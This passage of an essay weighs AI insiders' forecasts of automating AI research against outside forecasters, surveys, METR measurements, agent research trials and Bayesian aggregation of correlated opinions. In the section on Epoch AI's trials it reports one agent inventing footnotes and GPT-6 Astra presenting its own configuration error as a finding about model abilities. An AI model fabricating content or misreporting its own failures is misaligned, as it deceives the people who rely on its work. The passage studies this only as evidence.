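The forecasters had predicted 52% for 2025. That figure surprised Steinhardt in 2021, and he doubted that his own range would have reached 50%. AI came within two points of 52% three years early, so being close to the research hadn't made his expectations more accurate than theirs. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he writes that the forecasters had expected faster progress than he had, and that he probably expected faster progress than the typical machine-learning researcher.

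The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. They somewhat overestimated progress on a benchmark of how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them. As in the surveys of AI researchers, the error was larger for the language abilities that companies were investing heavily in.

In Steinhardt's contest, the generalists were less wrong than the specialist who organized it, but specialists did better in the 2022 tournament. Neither result supports a rule that one kind of forecaster will always be more accurate. Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly in mathematics than it did, so averaging their forecasts in 2022 would also have underestimated progress.

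### The panel's dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May to a question about artificial general intelligence. The median answer was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, both much later than an insider's forecast of two years.

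But the milestone is much harder to reach than automating AI research. A commercially available AI system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged against human performance in 2025. It also has to cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The panel forecast the year in which more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists, so the date allows time for doubters to change their minds.

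The dates are also conditional on this happening before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

An insider who expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 can therefore accept the panel's forecast of 2050, if they also think AI will be slow to match the best people in other occupations, such as lawyers, therapists and sales managers.

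One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures by how long the tasks take people. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

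Within three weeks, AI had made most of the progress that the panel expected in eight months. This is an imperfect test because the survey stayed open until May 11, so some people may have answered after seeing the result. Anthropic had also built the model before the survey began, which gave its staff an advantage on this question.

Benjamin Todd, another outsider and a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, overestimated the same model whose result showed the panel's forecasts to be too slow. Before METR published its figure, he explained in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's score on Anthropic's own index of test results implied about six hours, which was nearly twice the real figure.

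The superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress have since become at least as aggressive as the experts'. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts say 2030 and the public 2037. The institute also had 264 experts and superforecasters rate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and compared their answers with those they had given nine months earlier. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters may have sensibly corrected their views after the surprises of 2025, or they may be following a change of mood.

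### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees how much of their work AI would take over, while the polling firm Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that more than half of the staff thought AI could take on 80% or more of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. The average answers were 75% of working time for staff and 28% for US workers, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

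This prediction has a date and a number, so it is closer to forecasting one's own redundancy than anything in the July statement. But it is about what AI will be able to do, not who will keep a job. The staff also came from every department, so many weren't technical insiders.

The two groups do different jobs, which could explain part of the gap. Programmers make up a much larger share of Anthropic's staff than of the US workforce, and AI is better at programming than at nursing or driving, so both groups could be right about their own work.

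That explanation fails when both groups were asked about the same event. When asked whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 91% of the staff said yes, compared with 39% of US adults. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the published percentages leave out adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% depending on the question. If the same range applies here, 31% to 34% of all the adults surveyed said yes. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

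The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They disagree mainly about how fast it will improve, which nobody can observe directly. Staff have some relevant evidence, because they have watched several models improve before release. They also report much larger benefits: 59% said that a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But these are self-reports, and people who have just seen their own work change so much may expect the next four years to continue the same way.

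The survey can't yet show who is right. Morning Consult repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%. The public's small shift toward the staff's view may reflect the news that month, but it isn't evidence about what will happen by 2030.

### Whether 2026 caught careful outsiders out

The pace of AI research in 2026 allows a more direct comparison, because several careful outsiders had predicted it and METR later measured it. In the spring, Todd argued that there were signs of acceleration at Anthropic but that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd doubted this estimate, partly because programmers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

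Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true productivity gain at about 1.6 times, and members of the AI Futures Project told Todd their estimate was similar. Todd calculated that this gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times faster, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic itself estimated that progress would be less than twice as fast even if the staff were right about the fourfold gain.

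According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year as a whole. METR's evaluators had not expected a large acceleration either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), by an international group of more than 100 experts, was less specific. It states that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. This was a reasonable summary of the uncertainty, but it was too broad for any result to contradict.

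In November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Several outsiders then changed their views or took bolder ones. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company's policy defines as twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In the spring, Todd had expected that existing trends, if they continued, would lead to something like AGI in three to four years. Todd now extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the work could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

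Mowshowitz found people's surprise more striking than the news itself. He writes that those who changed their minds a great deal "had previously made a mistake", because insiders had been warning for months that things were moving quickly. Public evidence had also been accumulating. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published an estimate that AI was making the company's progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

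The insiders seem to have been closer on this question. The outsiders had good reason to discount staff's estimates of their own productivity, since self-reports had been badly wrong in 2025, but they seem to have discounted them too much. An exaggerated estimate can still contain real information, and replacing "four times" with "1.6 times" removed most of it.

How far off Greenblatt's forecast was depends on which estimate one accepts. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast at METR's central estimate, which is well above Greenblatt's range, and about 1.24 times as fast at its low estimate, which is within the range. Some of the gap between Todd's figure and METR's may also reflect real change, since Todd was describing the spring and METR was describing the autumn.

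Skeptics can also reply that this was one company in one year. Lorica points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Todd had noted in the spring that Anthropic had lagged behind on such measures and might have been catching up. If so, Anthropic's progress could have sped up even if progress among the leading developers had not. Because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence, outsiders can't check how well METR ruled out this explanation.

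Insiders' longer record is also more mixed than 2026 alone suggests. In 2025, Amodei's forecast about code came true late, and progress ran at about 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* had predicted. Someone who always expects AI to speed up will be right in the first year that it does, with or without special insight. Insiders would deserve more credit if they had expected little acceleration in 2025 and a lot in 2026.

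A fairer test would ask both groups the same questions in advance. METR (2025) tried this on a small scale with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much progress would accelerate if AI achieved various results in tests of its research ability. These questions help separate people who doubt that AI will pass the tests from people who expect it to pass but doubt that progress will accelerate much. Insiders could answer them too, with probabilities and dates. Todd's extrapolation already gives one such date. By mid-2027, Anthropic should be able to report whether Claude leads most of its research.

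## Inferring from AI research to other work

Suppose Anthropic reports in 2027 that Claude leads most of its research, and a year later that the company no longer needs human researchers. The implications for accountants, nurses and electricians would depend largely on whether AI research is one of the easier kinds of skilled work to automate or one of the hardest.

### Why AI research might go first

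Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may well automate AI research before most other work. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who are writing about their own companies.

AI research happens mostly on computers, so an agent doesn't need a body to do it. Much of it also produces a score. An agent that changes a training method can test the new version and try again the same night, whereas a teacher who changes how she explains fractions may wait a term to find out whether it helped. AI companies also have more data on their own work than on anyone else's, and understand it better. They have a strong commercial reason to automate it first, because faster research gives them an advantage over their rivals.

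*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, adds that researchers know their models' weaknesses and can pick tasks that avoid them. They also tend to train new models on the kind of work they do themselves. One company employee at the workshop was using internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models. A law firm that buys the same model lacks these advantages.

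### Why research judgment might go last

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued the opposite at a conference of machine-learning researchers in 2026. *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. For example, a computer can check whether a new model runs faster more easily than whether a research question was worth asking. Narayanan expects AI to do more and more of the building while people concentrate on evaluation, including deciding what AI systems should be like.

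He also points out that a company could mean two very different things by saying that its AI had built its own successor. The AI might have tried many small changes to a known design and kept the ones that worked, or it might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI. The first could happen soon and would imply little about other occupations.

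The line between checkable work and judgment is not fixed, however. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI can already predict which research ideas will work, and do so better than human experts. Choosing among ideas is easier to practice than inventing one, because experiments eventually show which predictions were right. But choosing well is part of what people mean by research judgment, and AI is getting better at it.

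The two views have nearly opposite implications for everyone else:

| Worker | If AI research goes early | If research judgment goes last |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | AI can do the job at about the same time | AI can already do the job |
| Accountant | AI can do the job later, once someone has collected the data and found ways to check the work | AI can already do the job |
| Head of a charity who decides what to fund | Perhaps much later, because good decisions take years to show | At about the same time |
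| Electrician | Depends on robots | Depends on robots |

The researchers' prediction is hard to turn into a forecast about work in general. AI research has quick scoring and plentiful data, which make it easier to believe that AI will soon take it over, but most other occupations have less of both. The stronger these reasons are, the less the automation of AI research implies about jobs such as accounting. If research judgment is the last skill to be automated, the redundancy of AI researchers would imply a great deal about other office work, but it would also be harder to expect within two years.

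### Agents with the questions of unpublished papers

Each view could be right about a different part of the job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents whole research projects. They used the central questions of two machine-learning papers that the researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles what a model expects.

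For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. Researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and produced finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand. Eleven answered a question about errors, and nine of those expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

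The agents' initial ideas were also similar to the human researchers' ideas, but the agents gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer they could consult rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, but they needed to start again with a better approach.

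A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the company's Codex tool, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, which suggests that the trouble wasn't specific to one company's model. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan, who helped run the test, had already argued publicly that AI lacks this kind of judgment. The team released the reviews and, for one of the two papers, detailed logs, so others can check its interpretation.

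Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from steadily improving scores on well-defined targets, which agents do well. If so, an AI company could automate most of the research it needs with a system that can't write a good conference paper. Its researchers would be right to predict their own redundancy, but that redundancy would be weak evidence that jobs consisting mainly of judgment will be automated.

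Later tests have used newer models. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote follow-ups to scientists' papers, and the scientists judged them without knowing which model had written which. They made 41 criticisms of how well the models had followed the requested direction, and 133 under "major weaknesses". Human papers attract criticism too, so these counts don't show how far the models fell short.

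*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) goes further by letting the agents choose the question. Two AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. AI reviewers are not ideal judges of AI papers, but their marks fit the same pattern of sound work on unremarkable ideas.

### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do its staff's work to the standard it expects of them. In the first trial, in February 2026, a researcher tried to hand over three of his own tasks. One was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes two hours. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text to one site and then made up the footnotes. Epoch AI notes that AI is often bad at things people find easy. It is therefore risky to assume that once AI can do AI research, it will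 be able to do all simpler office work.

In October, Epoch AI extended the trial to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person would have had to revise or reject every piece of work.

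The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who made that mistake would probably have noticed that the result was odd, and GPT-6 Astra had all the numbers it needed to notice this too.

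The November results again covered six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Models had improved a great deal since the summer, but on research tasks they still tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, much as the agents with the unpublished papers had done.

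The requirements that Fable 5.2 missed may be the hardest ones, but the trial also makes AI look somewhat less useful than it is. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the trial will always consist of work that AI can't yet do.

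### Paid work outside AI research

Epoch AI's staff study AI, so their tasks are still close to AI research. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and audio production. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same freelance project. The index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

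When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects. The Decoder reported 16.1% eight months later, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. People were still doing an essential part of AI research during this period, so automation of digital work in other fields can advance before AI researchers become redundant. An architect or animator can learn more from this index than from a researcher's prediction about research.

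Each of these projects has a written brief and ends with a file that someone can judge. Most jobs also involve finding out what the client wants, and dealing with the consequences if the work turns out to be wrong.

### From automated research to machines that can do most jobs

The fastest route to wide automation begins with AI taking over AI research. Research then speeds up enormously, and the resulting systems can soon do most other work. The trials suggest that AI can't yet complete the first step without people.

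For the second step, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at about today's running costs, a leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its existing chips. These automated researchers would make AI more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. But good ideas become harder to find. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists describe this with a number called *r*. In the simplest version, *r* is how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

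Each doubling of that total takes twice as much research as the last one did. Meanwhile the automated workforce has grown by a factor of 2^*r*, so the time needed changes like this:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1.5 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes nearly 15 months, and progress gradually slows even though no human is delaying it.

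Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from limited historical data from a period when people did the research.

Limits on computing power and training time may well hinder runaway acceleration in AI research. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, on the limited data available, such acceleration is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. A training run can also take three months or more, however capable the system that planned it. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic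 doesn't settle whether these limits would prevent runaway acceleration, because people were still doing part of the work.

The third step is from AI that is excellent at AI research to AI that can do most jobs. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed more fundamentally about this step than about speed. Some thought it obvious that such a system would be good at many other things. Others thought companies would first have to collect a lot of data about each kind of work and adapt the system to it.

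Even an AI that could do AI research might lack the information needed for other work. If a hospital wanted AI to decide which patients can go home, the best AI researcher in the world would not know how that hospital's wards work, which relatives can cope, or what the local nursing homes will accept. An AI might learn this from a few examples, as a new doctor does, or it might need thousands of records that nobody has kept. Other fields depend on slow trial and error. A materials scientist, human or AI, may have to make and test a new alloy before knowing what to try next.

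Faster AI research could help here too, because it might produce AI that learns from fewer examples. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether that is happening as companies automate more of their research. Until someone does, the inference from AI research to other work is fairly plausible for work done on a computer, where the Remote Labor Index shows AI improving quickly in several fields. It is much less certain for work that depends on local knowledge or physical experiments.

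### Hinton and the radiologists

Even when machines can do a task, the people who do it may keep their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, now one of Chan's co-authors, made the best-known forecast to run into this problem. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

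Both periods have passed. Narayanan says the number of employed radiologists has grown and that they have been enthusiastic about adopting AI. His version of the forecast, that radiologists would be "basically extinct in five years", is stronger than Hinton's, which was about how well machines would perform. But Hinton's advice to stop training people only made sense if better machines would remove most of the need for them.

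In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This fairly describes where AI has been useful in radiology, but it leaves out his advice to stop training radiologists, which is the part a medical student would have acted on.

Besides analyzing images, radiologists discuss cases with other doctors, advise on which scan to order, carry out some procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. When software makes one of these tasks faster and cheaper, doctors may order more scans, which creates more of the other tasks. After testing AI on his own work, Epoch AI's researcher warned that people who say a job is "just doing Y", and then predict when AI can do Y, will usually expect the job to disappear too early.

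Some people reply that radiology is a special case because radiologists have protections that illustrators and customer service agents lack. In the United States, AI products for radiology generally have to work alongside a licensed professional. Payment rules reward the doctor's labor more than the software's accuracy, and a hospital that relied on AI alone could expect to be sued if the AI missed a tumor. The supply of radiologists is also limited, so a fall in demand could lower their pay before it reduced their number.

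This reply weakens the case but doesn't refute it. Regulators may insist on a doctor partly because the software isn't yet good enough to work without one, in which case the law isn't holding it back. Many other workers also need licenses, including lawyers, pharmacists and pilots. Narayanan's example of translation doesn't depend on a license in the same way. He says that AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. He gives no figures for their pay, which could have fallen.

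Hinton understood image recognition extremely well, but he was predicting the future of other people's work and had never been a radiologist. AI researchers who predict their own redundancy at least know what their job involves besides writing code. In addition, no licensing requirement protects their jobs, and their employer builds the AI that would replace them. Hinton's mistake is therefore weak evidence against researchers' predictions about themselves. It is much stronger evidence against some researchers' further claim that everyone else's job will be automated soon afterwards.

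### When adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the tests with unpublished papers, argue that the speed of adoption will determine how quickly automation becomes widespread. In their account, "AI as Normal Technology", better models lead first to useful products, then to early adoption, and finally to a reorganization of work that takes decades. Narayanan therefore says that no laboratory advance by an AI company will suddenly put everyone out of work.

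His main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators without changing anything else, which didn't work. It took forty years to realize that electric power could go wherever it was needed, and to reorganize factories, training and labor law around that fact.

AI could spread faster than electric power did in factories. Owners of old factories had to rebuild them, but an online bookkeeping firm can switch to AI agents without rebuilding anything, and a new firm can use them from the start. A capable AI system could also help a company reorganize, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. Narayanan replies that software engineers adopted coding agents quickly, but the deeper reorganization of their industry has hardly begun.

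Unreliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. An employer can give an agent the 70% of tasks that it always gets right, but if it fails unpredictably on 30% of all tasks, someone has to check everything. Unreliability slows adoption now, but it is a technical problem that faster AI research might solve.

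Laws and physical limits are harder to remove with better software. Narayanan notes that clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients. Legislators can require a human doctor, driver or judge for as long as voters want one, although such a requirement becomes harder to defend if machines are clearly safer. Physical work can't be automated until there are capable robots.

The remaining argument is that people will want more of whatever becomes cheap. Narayanan estimates that employment in software engineering has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since the days of machine code, even though each generation of tools made programmers nearly ten times as productive. He divides their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining it, and says writing the code was only about a third of it. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer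 could finish 1.5 times as many projects. Employment would fall only if customers wanted less than 1.5 times as much software.

Growing demand for software protects engineers only while each new project needs some human work. Cash machines let banks open more branches, and the branches needed tellers for the work the machines couldn't do. If AI could decide what to build, write the code and maintain the finished product, customers could order a hundred times as much software without creating any jobs. The history of software offers no precedent for this, because no earlier tool could do all three. Some demand for human work would remain, because people want a human priest or a live musician for reasons other than efficiency.

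Narayanan's forecast also depends partly on choices that people haven't made yet. He thinks a future in which AI runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, and he wants policy to prevent it. He may succeed, but no parliament has passed such a law, so workers can't rely on it.

For any job, both routes matter, because a machine has to be able to do the work and an employer has to let it. A freelance bookkeeper works on a computer, needs no license in most places and produces accounts that software can partly check. If AI researchers turn out to be right about their own jobs, the bookkeeper should expect capable machines soon and few obstacles to using them. A nurse would have much less reason to change plans, because even a system that had replaced every researcher at Anthropic would still need a body, a hospital willing to trust it and patients willing to accept its care.

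## Combining the evidence into a probability

The bookkeeper's plans depend on how likely AI researchers are to be right about their own jobs. The likelihood ratio can turn their testimony into a probability if the reader applies it to one fixed claim. Here, the claim is that humans will stop being a meaningful part of AI research by the end of August 2028, two years after Jerry Tworek's interview. The claim counts as true if, by then, at least one leading AI company could send its researchers home for three months without slowing its research.

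Every input below is illustrative. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and readers should put in their own.

### From 20% to 33%

A reader might start with a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that AI will make researchers redundant within about two years, and then hear insiders claim that it will. If insiders are twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds double to 0.5, and the probability becomes 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. If they are 1.1 times as likely, the probability becomes 22%, and if they are five times as likely, it becomes 56%.

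| Starting estimate | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 56% |
| 50% | 52% | 67% | 83% |

The starting estimate matters as much as the testimony. Someone who starts at 5% and finds the insiders very convincing ends up at 21%, about where the person in the middle row started.

Tworek's wording, "at least" two more years, counts slightly against this claim, because he would be less likely to use it if he expected the claim to come true.

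### Where a ratio of 2 could come from

The harder part is estimating how often insiders would talk this way if the claim were false, because it could be false in very different ways. Researchers might become redundant in 2029, or they might still be essential in 2060. In the first case, insiders would be nearly right and would probably sound much as they do now.

| When humans stop being a meaningful part of AI research | Probability before the testimony | Chance that insiders would talk this way | Probability after |
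|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2028 | 20% | 84% | 33% |
| September 2028 to August 2032 | 24% | 70% | 33% |
| Later or never | 56% | 30% | 33% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the other two figures in its row, divided by the sum of the three products. All three products are 0.168, so the three futures end up equally likely. Insiders would talk this way 84% of the time if the claim is true and 42% of the time, on average, across the two rows in which it is false, which gives the ratio of 2.

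The chance of automation by August 2032 rises from 44% to 67%. Insiders' testimony is better evidence of whether automation is near than of whether it will come in 2028 or 2030. Dario Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic came true about a year late, so insiders would probably say "two years" even if automation were three or four years away.

Several earlier findings bear on these chances:

| Finding | Effect on the ratio |
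|---|---|
| Insiders use models before the public does | Up, because they would notice if the newest models were disappointing |
| METR's evaluators had not expected a large acceleration at Anthropic, but concluded there probably was one | Up, because inside evidence persuaded people who had not chosen to work there |
| Company researchers also saw a clear path to automation in anonymous interviews | Up a little, because sales talk explains less of what they say |
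| People who expect automation are more likely to join AI companies | Down, because insiders would expect it even if it were far off |
| Programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was costing them time | Down, because a feeling of speed can produce the same prediction |

If company culture and self-selection would lead insiders to talk this way 76% of the time even when the claim is false, the ratio falls to 1.1. For the ratio to reach 5, that figure would have to be about 17%, which means insiders would mostly stay quiet whenever automation was more than two years away. That is hard to believe, since Avital Balwit wrote in 2024, when she worked at Anthropic, that she might have only three working years left.

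A likelihood ratio near 1.1 seems about right for one public prediction by a founder who is raising money. A higher ratio of 2 is reasonable for the whole body of testimony, because it includes anonymous answers and statements from people who have worked with unreleased models.

### Evidence the reader has already counted

Suppose a reader gave the claim a 10% chance in the spring. Over the summer, AI companies published test results that the reader judged 2.25 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, which raised the estimate to 20%. In August, a researcher says those results have convinced him. If the reader multiplies the odds by 2.25 again, the estimate rises to 36%, although the reader has learned almost nothing since the results came out. The researcher may understand the results better than the reader, so his opinion can still add a little evidence.

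*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) builds this precaution into the mathematics. The model's starting probability represents the background information that the listener and all the experts share. After a correction for bias, an expert moves the estimate only to the extent that their probability differs from the starting probability.

The 20% should include everything the reader knows from published tests, company reports and news. It should leave out insiders' forecasts, because the ratio accounts for those afterwards. A reader who arrived at 20% partly because Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of something similar by the end of 2028 has already counted Clark's forecast and shouldn't count it again in the ratio.

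Insiders can add private information. Suppose a researcher says that her own estimate has risen from 20% to 50% since January. Her odds went from 0.25 to 1, so she gave the new evidence a likelihood ratio of 4. If published results account for a factor of 2, what she has seen inside the company accounts for the other factor of 2. A reader whose 20% estimate already includes the published results should then move to 33% rather than 50%, assuming she weighs evidence well.

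It helps to ask an insider what changed their mind and whether outsiders could have seen it. "The new model ran my experiment for four days and found the fault in my design" is stronger evidence than "look at the trend", because outsiders can already see the trend. Such information doesn't stay private for long, since outsiders can try the model themselves once the company releases it. After that, repeating the insider's story adds little.

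### How many opinions a thousand signatures are worth

Researchers share information with one another as well as with the public. Of the 1,134 people who signed the July statement on its first day, 863 worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Many had probably used the same internal models and joined the same conversations. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines the case where a decision-maker hears from experts whose opinions are not independent because they share some information.

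Treating the signatures as independent leads to absurd results. Suppose each one is very weak evidence for the 2028 claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1.01. By thezvi's count, the list had 1,224 names a day after publication. Their combined ratio would be 1.01^1,224, or about 195,000, which would raise a 20% estimate to 99.998%.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. This smaller number is the effective number of opinions. Suppose *n* researchers each estimate a date, and their errors are typically the same size. Let σ² be the variance of one researcher's error, a measure of how widely it spreads. Let ρ be the correlation between any two researchers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always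 move together. The error of the researchers' average estimate then has this variance:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

If the researchers were independent, the average of *k* of them would have a variance of σ² / *k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number:

effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3 between opinions, the 1,134 names from the first day count as 3.3 independent opinions. Another 90 names brought the total to 1,224 on the second day, which still counts as 3.3.

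| Number of people | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,224 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many people join, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

Kahn reaches the same formula for experts who give probabilities, which connects it to the likelihood ratio. If everyone says the same thing, the group's ratio is one person's ratio raised to the power of the effective number. With an effective number of 3.3, a ratio of 1.01 per signature becomes 1.01^3.3, or about 1.03, which raises the reader's probability from 20% to about 20.5%. For the group's ratio to reach 2, each person's ratio would have to be about 1.23.

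The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations measured in other fields, all of them higher. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its page sales from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures were 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modeling. These may overstate the problem, though, if they compare the experts' answers rather than their errors. Two excellent weather forecasters give similar answers partly because both are right, and the formula should discount their agreement only to the extent that their errors are correlated.

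Broomell and Budescu trace such agreement to shared training, shared data and open discussion, all of which are common among AI researchers. They also cite a 1978 result by Hogarth that adding an expert who thinks differently can be better than adding the one with the best individual record. Ten members of one research team whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent opinions, fewer than two people with unrelated errors. After hearing from several Anthropic researchers, a reader would probably learn more from a skeptical academic or an engineer at a Chinese laboratory than from another Anthropic researcher.

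The formula depends on assumptions that the July statement doesn't meet very well:

- **Equal accuracy:** everyone's errors are typically the same size. A chief scientist who has seen every internal result counts the same as a new employee.
- **Equal correlation:** every pair of people is equally correlated. Two colleagues at Anthropic probably have more in common than either has with somebody at Meta. When correlations differ, it may be possible only to put limits on the effective number, as Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found for some cases.
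- **No shared lean:** errors are as likely to be early as late. If insiders reliably name dates that are three years too early, the average of a thousand answers will still be three years too early, and the reader has to correct for that separately.
- **Bell-shaped errors:** very large mistakes are rare. AI forecasts have sometimes missed by decades.

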